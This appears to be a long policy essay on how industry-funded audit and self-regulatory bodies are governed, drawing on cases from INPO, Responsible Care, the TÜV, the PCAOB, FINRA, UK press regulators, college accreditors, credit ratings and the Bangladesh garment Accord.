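In March 2002, the operators of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor vessel. There was no accident, but *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue for the American nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

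INPO had been evaluating Davis-Besse since at least the early 1990s. INPO shows its grades only to chief executives and site managers, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had warned the company or given the plant good marks. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had compared some of INPO's earlier findings at the plant with the government's. In its 1994 reply, the NRC conceded that the two might appear inconsistent but said that the overall assessments were in "substantial agreement". Their agreement does not show that the assessments were correct.

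After the hole came to light, INPO told the industry in a blunt report that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of this in November 2002 because someone leaked the report to the New York Times. INPO had not softened the finding for its members, but it had not intended anyone else to read it. This secrecy may help INPO discover problems, since executives might be less open with it if it published everything. It also means that the public has to rely on the NRC.

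The NRC had missed the hole too, and had allowed the plant to delay a shutdown for inspection. Its task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to review relevant operating experience adequately. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Schaefer that the NRC had given Davis-Besse little attention because it was busy with other plants. He also thought the NRC was under pressure from the industry and the government to keep owners' costs down.

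The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether the industry's payments compromise INPO's impartiality. The Davis-Besse case does not settle that question, because the NRC, a regulator with no utility executives on its board, made much the same mistake. But the case is evidence against the claim that insiders' knowledge lets them see what outsiders miss, since hundreds of industry experts had not prevented the problem either.

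### Why self-policing suited nuclear power

Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Rees called them hostages of each other for this reason. In the earlier model of 20 member firms, dropping a check saved each firm $2 million and an exposure cost the members only $10 million in total, so they had reason to keep the check only if the chance of exposure was above 20%. If an exposure would cost the industry $1 billion, they would have reason to keep it at any chance above 0.2%.

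However, each firm would be tempted to cheat. A firm that evades the check by itself saves $2 million and bears only a twentieth of the expected loss, so cheating pays unless the chance of exposure is above 4%. If the chance is between 0.2% and 4%, every firm has an incentive to vote for a strict rule and then try to evade it, so somebody still has to enforce the rule. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes this free riding as one of the main problems with self-regulation.

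The insurer and the NRC helped INPO with enforcement. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) draws on Rees's work to list several conditions that favoured INPO, including the small number of companies and government regulation that reduced competition among them. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish firms that took advantage of the system.

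The oil spill commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO, but warned against copying it exactly. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, so an engineer from one can usefully inspect another. Oil companies move between sites, use more varied technology and worry about revealing it to competitors. The commission also wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because it doubted that the public would trust a safety inspector controlled by the industry's lobbyists.

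### Responsible Care and its critics

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. Its Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations created environmental codes of this kind only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

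Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no targets for what those practices had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices.

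Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

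Some scholars thought peer pressure and shared knowledge would be enough. At the association's many meetings, executives from leading companies could embarrass the laggards and offer them advice. In Australia, Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) called Responsible Care far-reaching and sophisticated, but also identified collective-action problems and other weaknesses in it.

### Did members clean up faster?

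King and Lenox tested the optimistic view with data on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Since 1987 the US government had required larger facilities to report the toxic chemicals they released, and King and Lenox used the figures for 246 chemicals from 1987 to 1996. This period included years before and after Responsible Care began. Of the firms studied, 130 were members of the scheme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

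Adding up pounds of waste would treat a deadly poison like a mild solvent, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A facility's total for the year was

$$E = \sum_c w_c \, e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ released and $w_c$ is its weight. To set the weights, they took the size of spill that a company must report to the government and divided one by that number of pounds. For the most toxic chemicals the threshold is one pound, while for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000, so a pound of the former counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter.

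They then estimated how much a facility of the same size and type would normally release that year, and compared this with the actual figure to see whether the facility was unusually clean or dirty. They averaged the results for each firm, giving more weight to its larger facilities, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They had the most to gain from a good reputation and perhaps the most to learn. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison, which adjusted for size, initial pollution and other differences.

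That result became statistically insignificant when the researchers compared each firm or facility only with itself over time. This method controls for permanent differences between firms, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

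The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among non-members. Responsible Care might have contributed to this by drawing attention to the firms outside it, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms. And the study did not measure some of what the codes covered, such as emergency preparations.

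Even so, the results are a serious problem for the claim about obedience. Responsible Care's members might have followed every code their association wrote without reducing pollution any faster, because the codes set no level to reach. King and Lenox suggested the scheme could even provide a "smoke screen" by making clean and dirty companies look alike. They thought self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders" who could see what each firm was doing.

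### Adding outside certification

The association later adopted part of this remedy by making outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside Responsible Care from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average.

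The results for accidents were similar. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not entirely separate evidence. Serious accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect.

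Certification may have failed to help because it did not change the standard. An outside certifier can check that a company has a plan for reducing waste, but cannot fail a dirty plant for its pollution if the code sets no limit. In Gujarat, auditors checked plants against limits set by law, and the regulator could close the worst offenders. Adding an outsider to a member body may achieve little if the members still decide what the outsider checks.

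### How German boiler owners won public trust

Germany's TÜV bodies, which now test lifts, electrical appliances and much else, began as associations of boiler owners. In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. An inspector could have found the crack that caused it, but Baden had no boiler inspections. On 6 January 1866, 22 local entrepreneurs founded an inspection association with the support of Baden's government, according to the exhibition Meile der Innovationen.

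The association was voluntary and followed an English model. Its German name described it as a society for monitoring and insuring steam boilers. Its members therefore had a financial reason, like the nuclear operators, to find faults before they caused accidents.

Prussia, the largest German state, began with mandatory checks by government inspectors in 1856, but TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* calls these checks largely inadequate. Boiler owners in the Prussian Rhineland formed their own association six years after Mannheim's, and its engineers replaced state inspectors in checking boilers. TÜV Rheinland, which grew out of that association, reports that accidents fell even as the number of boilers rose sharply.

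Both accounts come from companies describing their own origins, and safer boilers could also explain some of the fall. But governments evidently came to trust the associations. Their success led the authorities to abandon state inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. In DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*, Michael Adams, who has researched the system, says the state in effect privatised the technical side of safety supervision.

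In Baden, the state encouraged owners to organise where no inspections existed. In Prussia, the state had its own inspectors and could compare the associations' results with theirs before handing the work over to the associations. Prussian owners who wanted to keep officials out of their factories also had an incentive to make private inspection credible.

Boilers were also an easier case than pollution. An explosion destroyed the owner's property, killed the owner's workers and was impossible to hide, so lenient inspections did members little good. A chemical company that releases slightly too much waste may save money while its neighbours bear the harm, and nobody may notice for years. An association of owners is more likely to inspect honestly when the failures it looks for harm its own members.

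### Which claims support membership

The claim that audited firms have useful knowledge supports consulting them and borrowing their staff. INPO's visiting inspectors would have known just as much about reactors if a public body had borrowed them, although utilities might have been less willing to lend their best people to a body they did not control. The American Petroleum Institute also had plenty of knowledge, and its weak standards show the danger of letting the experts' employers decide.

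An audit body's need for access is a reason to require firms to provide it, wherever a law or contract can do so. Where neither can, the body may have to admit firms to get access, but it could still admit them as what ISO/IEC call participants, who accept the rules without voting on them. Firms' willingness to pay is likewise a reason to collect their money, by compulsory levy if possible, but does not in itself justify giving them a vote on how to spend it.

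Responsible Care gives little support to the idea that firms should write the rules because they will then obey them. If firms could comment on a draft but not vote on it, they could point out impractical requirements without being able to remove demanding ones. They might be less committed to the resulting code, but under Responsible Care, commitment to an undemanding code did not visibly reduce pollution.

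The strongest argument for admitting audited firms is that membership gives the audit body power to demand repairs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could make chief executives answer to their peers, whose opinion they valued and whose businesses might be ruined by an accident at their own plants. The executives may have taken this seriously because they controlled INPO's board, but no one has tested whether they would have done so otherwise. The threat of expulsion also works only if leaving would hurt the firm. A utility that left INPO could have lost its insurance, while a chemical company that left Responsible Care had much less to fear.

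## Rules that admit firms but limit their power

Lawmakers have written several kinds of rules that involve audited firms in the audit body without letting them run it. The firms may pay for the body, join it or sit on its board, but the rules limit what they can do in those roles. Each rule blocks one way of influencing an audit and leaves others open.

### A levy that accounting firms cannot withhold

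In 2000 the accounting firms' association refused to pay some of the Public Oversight Board's invoices. When Congress created the PCAOB two years later, it gave the new board a compulsory levy, the accounting support fee. For 2026 the levy is $306.0 million, about 85% of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Public companies pay $280.3 million of it, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. Accounting firms do not pay the levy, so they cannot withhold it if they dislike an inspection.

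Congress also limited accountants' votes in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires that exactly two of the PCAOB's five members be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, they must have been out of practice for at least five years. The accountants can explain how audits work, but the other three members can outvote them.

The levy protects the PCAOB's own income, but a public company still pays its auditor and can replace it. PCAOB inspections, like the re-checks in Gujarat, only make a lenient auditor more likely to be caught.

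The levy also gives the government power over the PCAOB's funding, because the SEC approves the budget and levy every year. The SEC appoints the board members and has been able to remove them without showing cause since the Supreme Court decided *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* in 2010.

The SEC has recently made heavy use of these powers. Ho's *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025) reports that in December 2025, after pressure from the SEC, the PCAOB's members voted to cut the budget by 9.4%, the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* forecast that the PCAOB's staff would fall from 864 to 817 during 2026. In January 2026 the SEC filled four of the five seats with new people, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The new chair, Demetrios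 Logothetis, had retired from the accounting firm EY in 2019 after 40 years there, long enough ago to satisfy the five-year rule.

The new board is reconsidering much of the PCAOB's work. It planned to ask the public which parts of a new quality-control standard for accounting firms were unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). Cohn reported that Logothetis outlined an overhaul of inspections in June (*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026) and that in August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

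An SEC that wanted weaker oversight could get it by cutting the PCAOB's budget. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that the levy that funds the PCAOB "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers, which gives him a political reason to keep it low. None of this proves that accounting firms arranged the cuts. The 2026 budget is only about 6% below the one for 2024, and a smaller PCAOB might still inspect well.

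Confidentiality is another weak point. By law, the PCAOB must keep an investigation confidential until it settles the case or reaches a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" cases so that nothing comes out for years, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers to run its own group for investigating auditors, and the article suggests that enforcement may be moving to the SEC. Since the SEC does not have the same duty of confidentiality, the public might hear of misconduct sooner, even as the PCAOB loses influence.

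### A stockbrokers' regulator with outsiders in half the seats

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers, and its members are the firms it disciplines. Its by-laws require more "public" governors than industry governors, according to FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*. This rule is a little weaker than requiring a public majority, because the chief executive also has a seat and belongs to neither group. FINRA lists 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, so the public governors hold half of the 22 seats.

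If all the industry governors voted together, they would need only two more votes for a majority. Those votes might come from the public governors, depending on who counts as "public". FINRA's *Article I Definitions* allows a person who worked for a broker to become a public governor after one year away, if they have no remaining material business relationship with the industry. The current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, former SEC officials, and the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund.

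PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* argued that public governors often gave the securities industry extra representation. PIABA has its own interests, since it is an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. It raised concerns about five of the 13 public governors at the time, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. A long career in an industry does not prove that someone will favour it, but a one-year gap is a weak safeguard when two votes could decide the matter.

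Brokers elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the rest of its members from its nominating committee's list. The industry governors therefore help choose the public governors.

Brokers must be FINRA members to do business, so funding it is compulsory in practice. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading and number of staff, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). FINRA sets its budget assuming it will have no money from fines to spend, so it does not need to fine firms to pay its examiners.

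Industry governors still have a say in the total. FINRA says the current and most recent chairs of the board's finance committee come from member firms. In March 2026 FINRA returned $100 million in fees to its members, and its operating budget for the year was about 10% lower than in 2025. People whose firms would receive the money helped decide whether to return it or spend it on supervision. The rebate may still have been sensible, since FINRA is a non-profit and had received more money than it expected.

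### What FINRA caught and what it missed

From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 member firms and banned an average of 433 individuals from the industry each year, according to Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*. Expulsion puts a broker out of business, so the threat of it is a much stronger deterrent than it was in Responsible Care.

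The SEC and the courts limit FINRA's power. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine of violating an order more than 35,000 times. After the ruling, FINRA changed its rules to require such reviews, and a judge later dismissed Alpine's wider constitutional challenge, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

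FINRA's best-known failures involved two very large frauds. Bowsher, who had led the Public Oversight Board, chaired the four-member committee that investigated them. All the committee's members were FINRA public governors.

The financier Allen Stanford sold investors about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor that the certificates might be a fraud. One source, the SEC's Fort Worth office, sent a letter explaining why the returns were "too good to be true". The predecessor's Dallas staff cut short their investigation because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. They fined Stanford's firm $10,000 over its advertising. FINRA did not start a fraud investigation until January 2008, by which time many more people had invested.

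Bernard Madoff concealed his fraudulent investment business from FINRA, which had no authority over investment advisers. FINRA's routine examinations relied mainly on information from the firms themselves. The committee told FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on members' data and to check some of it with banks and outside auditors.

Bowsher and colleagues blamed poor training, unclear authority and bad record-keeping, and did not accuse industry governors of protecting either firm. They were FINRA governors themselves, so they were not ideally placed to look for interference by fellow governors. But the delay over Stanford could have happened without interference. The SEC, which has no brokers on its board, wrote the warning letter in July 2005 and did not shut him down until February 2009. Changing who sits on a board does little to stop examiners from accepting a firm's own account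 of its business.

### Keeping editors off the board

After journalists at the *News of the World* hacked people's phones, a British inquiry led by Lord Justice Leveson considered how to regulate newspapers. Many people had distrusted the old Press Complaints Commission because it was too close to the industry and its editors, according to Inforrm (2013), a media law blog. In its 2012 report, the inquiry proposed a way for newspapers to keep paying for their regulator without controlling it.

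The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) created a Recognition Panel to decide whether a press regulator meets the charter's 29 criteria. The panel does not regulate newspapers itself. Under the criteria, neither the industry nor the government may influence appointments to the regulator's board. Serving editors and politicians cannot sit on the board, and a clear majority of its members must be independent of the press.

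Editors can still advise on the code of standards, but the board has the final say. The board and the industry agree funding for four or five years at a time, so publishers cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next month's payment, though they may still remember the ruling when they negotiate the next settlement.

Publishers could also avoid the criteria, because recognition was voluntary. Most national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which began work in 2014 and did not apply for recognition. Most of IPSO's board members come from outside the industry, as the charter requires. But publishers pay for IPSO through a company they control, and a committee made up mostly of editors writes the code that IPSO uses to judge newspapers.

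Impress, a smaller regulator, made the opposite choice. It writes its own code, and the Press Recognition Panel approved Impress in October 2016. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, challenged that decision in court and lost, as Law Gazette reported. The panel reviews Impress every three years, and its *2025 Cyclical Review of IMPRESS* (2025) describes the third review.

Impress has mainly attracted small publishers. In its early years, it relied on money from a charity funded by the family of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. This funding made it less dependent on publishers, but newspapers could object that its main donor had a quarrel with the tabloids.

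Parliament had meant to pressure publishers to join a recognised regulator. Under a 2013 law, those that stayed outside one could have had to pay both sides' costs in some court cases, even if they won. No government brought the measure into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024, so the charter's strictest rules applied mainly to publishers that had volunteered for them.

A simple comparison of complaints at IPSO and Impress would not show how well the charter's rules work, because the two regulators oversee very different publications and a publisher willing to accept stricter rules may behave better anyway.

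### Separating college accreditors from trade associations

Colleges in the United States need accreditation before their students can receive federal grants and loans. Many accreditors are membership bodies made up of the colleges they check. In 1992 Congress required accreditors to be "separate and independent" from related trade associations and to put members of the public on their boards, according to the Center for American Progress (2019).

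The Code of Federal Regulations (2018), in section 602.14 of Title 34, requires the accreditor to collect its dues separately from those of any related trade association. The accreditor must also set its own budget without review by, or consultation with, any other organisation. Members of the public must hold at least one-seventh of the seats on its decision-making body.

Under the budget rule, a college trade association cannot block an accreditor's investigation by refusing to pay for it, as the accountants' association did in 2000. But the regulation allows the two to share staff, equipment and premises, so an accreditor could meet every requirement on dues and still work in the same building as the colleges' lobbyists.

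Member colleges also keep most of the power. A commission with 21 seats needs only three members of the public, and employees of the colleges it accredits could hold the other 18. If the colleges agreed on an easy standard for everyone, as the 20 firms did in the earlier model, the three public members could object but not stop it.

eCFR's *Title 34* (2024) defines a member of the public to exclude anyone who works for, owns, advises or helps to govern a college that the agency accredits. It also excludes their spouses, parents, children and siblings. But it sets no waiting period, so a college president with no remaining tie could qualify immediately after retiring. A professor at a college accredited by a different agency could also qualify.

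Some accreditors can get a waiver from the separation rule. They must still control their budgets and administration enough to work independently, and may give the trade association only information that they also give the public, according to FindLaw's *Purpose and organization* (2025). They must reapply for the waiver each time they seek federal recognition. In May 2026 the Department of Education shared draft rules that would define "related trade association" more precisely, according to the American Council on Education's *Summary Proposed Accreditation Rule* (2026).

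The separation rule keeps a trade association away from an accreditor's budget, but it cannot make the accreditor demanding. Despite the rule, there was a serious failure at the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, which kept approving campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, until the chain went bankrupt in 2015. The government withdrew the accreditor's recognition in 2016, restored it in 2018 and withdrew it again in 2022.

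### Assigning rating agencies to bonds

None of these rules stops a company from choosing the auditor or rating agency that examines it. Senator Al Franken proposed ending that choice for some credit ratings during the debate over the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform. His proposal covered structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. An outside body would have chosen the agency that rated each product, so the issuer could no longer have shopped for a generous one, even if it still paid the fee.

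The final law required the SEC to study an assignment system and then introduce one unless it decided that an alternative would better serve investors and the public, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012 and compared three options, as the law firm Orrick summarised it:

- An outside body could assign agencies to products.
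- The SEC could strengthen an existing rule that gives agencies the issuer did not hire the same information as the one it did, so that they can publish rival ratings.
- The SEC could change how agencies earn their fees in order to reward accuracy.

SEC staff recommended a roundtable. They wanted more research before the SEC decided, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The commissioners, who would have had to vote for any new system, expressed no view on the findings in the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system.

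The SEC does not seem to have formally rejected the idea or given a single reason for dropping it. The staff's doubts and the SEC's legal freedom to prefer an alternative probably both contributed. The law set a deadline for the study but none for the assignment system, so the SEC could keep discussing the idea without deciding.

Under the scheme, the outside body would also need to reward accuracy, as the organisers did in Gujarat, because random assignment would give every agency its share of work whether its ratings were good or bad. This would be harder in practice than in Gujarat, where the organisers could repeat a pollution reading within weeks, because it can take years to learn whether a bond rating was right.

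Suppose an agency rates 100 bonds as having a 2% risk of default over five years, when the true risk is 4%. Inspectors would expect two defaults if the rating were right and four at the true risk. But if each bond defaults independently, there is about a 23% chance of two defaults or fewer even at the true risk. The assigning body would have waited five years and might still mistake the lenient agency for an accurate one. Ratings of mortgage securities are even harder to judge, because the securities tend to default together.

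Assignment would also leave open who controls the body that does the assigning. The law allowed that body to be a self-regulatory organisation, whose board might have included rating agencies or bond issuers. An issuer might also get around the assigned rating by buying a second, more flattering one, if the rules allowed it.

The table compares the five rules. "Who selects" refers to the people or organisations that do the checking.

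| Rule | Who governs | Who pays | Who selects | Who publishes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy (PCAOB) | Five members appointed by the SEC, two of them accountants | Public companies and brokers | The PCAOB chooses its inspectors, but companies still choose their auditors | The PCAOB, though enforcement cases stay confidential until they end | The SEC can cut the budget and replace the members |
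| Half the board for outsiders (FINRA) | 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive | Brokers, who must be members | FINRA | FINRA | It missed the Stanford and Madoff frauds |
| No serving editors (recognised UK press regulators) | A board with a clear independent majority | Publishers, although Impress first relied on a charity | The regulator | The regulator | Most national newspapers joined IPSO, which did not seek recognition |
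| Separation from trade associations (US college accreditors) | A body with at least one-seventh public members | Colleges, through separate dues | The accreditor | The accreditor | One accreditor approved Corinthian campuses until the chain went bankrupt |
| Assignment by an outside body (proposed for bond ratings) | A public body or a self-regulatory organisation | Bond issuers | The assigning body | The rating agency | The SEC never adopted it |

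## Supply chains where buyers are members and suppliers are audited

In supply chains, the audit body's members are usually buyers, and the suppliers it inspects have no vote in how it is run. FINRA, by contrast, inspects brokers and has brokers on its board. A buyer has less to fear from a strict inspection than a broker does, because any violations would be the supplier's.

A bad finding can still hurt the buyer by embarrassing a brand whose name is on the clothes, or by showing that the brand's own prices and deadlines caused the violation. It can also give the buyer a reason to move its orders, which usually hurts the supplier and its workers more than the buyer.

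### Which findings a buyer would welcome

Suppose inspectors find locked fire exits at a factory that makes shirts for a brand. In this invented example, new doors would cost the factory $10,000 and remove a 1% chance each year of a fatal fire that would cost the brand $30 million. The brand would save an expected $300,000 a year and pay nothing for the doors, so it should want inspectors to find the problem.

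Now suppose the factory's workers do illegal overtime because the brand keeps changing its orders at short notice. Ordering earlier would cost the brand $2 million a year in unsold stock. Each year there is a 2% chance that a journalist exposes the overtime, which would cost the brand $10 million. Its expected loss is therefore $200,000 a year. If an inspector has already written down the cause, the brand can no longer claim ignorance, and exposure would cost it $15 million, raising its expected loss to $300,000.

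The inspector's report therefore leaves the brand $100,000 a year worse off if the brand keeps ordering as before, and $1.8 million worse off if it changes. The brand would prefer a report that recorded the overtime but left out the reason for it. The FLA's report on Foxconn left out Apple's ordering practices, although there is no evidence that Apple asked for this.

Low pay can work the same way if the buyer's price does not cover legal wages. But buyers should welcome evidence that a supplier has faked its payroll records or secretly passed orders to another factory, because the supplier has deceived them too.

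The buyer's freedom to leave also affects what inspectors can discover. If a worker thinks a bad report will make the factory lose its main customer, she has a reason to say conditions are fine, and her manager has the same reason to coach her. Even an honest inspector working for a buyer that wants the truth may not learn it, unless the buyer has promised to stay while the factory makes repairs.

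Workers may not know which brands they sew for. Human Rights Watch's *Labor and Human Rights Groups Urge Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives and Business Associations* explains that public supplier lists let workers and their unions find out and take complaints directly to the brand. A list also makes it harder for a brand to distance itself from a factory after a disaster.

### A certificate issued three weeks before a fire

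On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed nearly 300 workers. All but one of the exits were locked, and metal bars covered the windows. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, the safety and workers' rights standard of Social Accountability International (SAI), an American non-profit.

*Responsibility Outsourced* (Finnegan 2013), a report for the American union federation AFL-CIO, describes how this happened. SAI's system had approved an Italian company, RINA, to certify factories, and RINA subcontracted the inspection to a local firm. Neither SAI nor RINA had ever visited the factory, which had not registered with the government.

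Buyers should want to know about problems like locked exits, but those who trust a certificate have little reason to look for themselves. Finnegan blames the influence of the big companies that fund SAI and similar groups. The AFL-CIO has an interest in this argument because it wants unions to have a larger role, and several layers of subcontracting with nobody checking the work could have caused the same failure without corporate pressure.

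Finnegan also argues that such schemes withheld information about dangerous factories from workers and governments. This criticism applies even when inspections are good, because a confidential report of locked exits may help a brand decide whether to place another order, but the people working inside don't see it.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. The year before, TÜV Rheinland had audited one of those factories for a scheme run by a European association of retailers and importers. TÜV Rheinland later pointed out that a social audit does not assess a building's structural safety. An auditor with no ties to any brand would probably have missed the danger too, because the standard did not require an engineer.

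Two new inspection programmes followed. Forty brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed the first, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015 the number of brands had grown to 220. A group of mostly North American retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, set up the second, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, instead of signing the Accord. Both programmes were to last five years.

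| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Companies and unions | Companies |
| Seats | Three for companies, three for unions | Four for companies, four for outsiders |
| Chair | Chosen by the ILO | An independent chair |
| Binding force | Unions could take a company to arbitration | Companies made commitments to one another, which unions could not enforce |
| Publication | Inspection reports and repair plans for named factories | Repair plans for named factories |
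| Factories | More than 1,600 | More than 600 by the end |
| Repairs completed by 2018, by its own count | Roughly 85% to 90% | 93% |

Companies held three of the seven seats on the Accord's steering committee. They also funded the Accord in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The WRC's rule against company seats and company money would have forbidden both.

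The Accord also limited companies' power by requiring its chief inspector to be independent of companies, unions and factories. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's work without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence, and the inspector had to publish each report within six weeks. The Nation's *This Is How You Make Garment Factories Safer* contrasted the Accord's inspectors with the auditors that companies such as Walmart had used. It called those auditors' work effectively a "corporate rubber stamp".

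The contract also dealt with findings that buyers would rather avoid. Companies had to agree prices that let factories afford repairs. With some exceptions, they also had to maintain their orders from Bangladesh for the first two years, which made it harder to respond to a bad report by leaving the country. But the Accord kept confidential which brand used which factory, whereas the FLA names the brand and withholds the factory.

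In 2016 the two global union federations used their power to enforce the contract, bringing arbitration cases that accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers' factories. An outside director on the Alliance's board could object to a brand's conduct but had no comparable way to make it pay.

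### What the repair rates show

The Alliance's repair rate was at least as high as the Accord's, which weakens the case that the Accord's union board members and binding arbitration made the difference. The Alliance reported that 428 factories had finished all the material repairs in their original plans. The Accord had far more factories but counted fewer than 200 that had finished their original repairs by mid-2018.

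However, each body counted its own repairs, and the two worked mostly in different factories. Both also barred suppliers that refused to make repairs, which can raise the average without making any building safer. If 80 factories have completed 95% of their repairs and 20 have completed 50%, the average is 86%. Barring the 20 raises it to 95%.

Some factories supplied members of both bodies, which allows a better comparison. In 2016 the WRC and three other labour groups reviewed 175 factories that the Alliance had rated as on track. They concluded, largely from the Accord's published records, that more than half still lacked adequate fire exits. This suggests that the Alliance's ratings were generous, although a factory could be on track under a revised schedule before it had repaired its worst hazards. The four groups were also not neutral, because they had signed the Accord as witnesses.

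Both programmes probably made factories much safer. The Alliance's members had reason to take fire safety seriously even without unions to enforce their promises, since another disaster could have ruined their reputations. The Accord's advantage should be greatest where a finding would cost the buyer money, as in the arbitration cases. Neither programme tested whether this holds for wages or overtime, because both dealt mainly with safety.

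### The Accord today

The International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021) announced a successor agreement, which took effect that September and allowed the programme to expand to other countries. Companies and unions renewed it in 2023, and Pakistan now has its own Accord. In Bangladesh, the work continues under an addendum called the Bangladesh Safety Program, which the International Accord describes as a legally binding agreement between brands and unions. The program covers inspections, repairs, safety training, complaints and disclosure.

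In 2020 the Accord handed its Bangladeshi operations, including its inspectors, to the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board has equal numbers of seats for brands, unions and factory owners. The audited firms therefore now help govern the inspections. They have a strong interest in avoiding expensive repairs, but they cannot outvote the brands and unions together, and the brands' contract with the unions remains in force. If the council's inspections weakened, the unions could still hold brands to their commitments, but they would find it harder to prove a breach without good inspection reports.

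### Electronics and minerals

The computers that run AI models come from long supply chains. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, TSMC makes them, and manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the servers. The metals in the servers come from mines and smelters in many countries. Nvidia, TSMC and Foxconn all belong to the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), the main industry body for checking working conditions in electronics.

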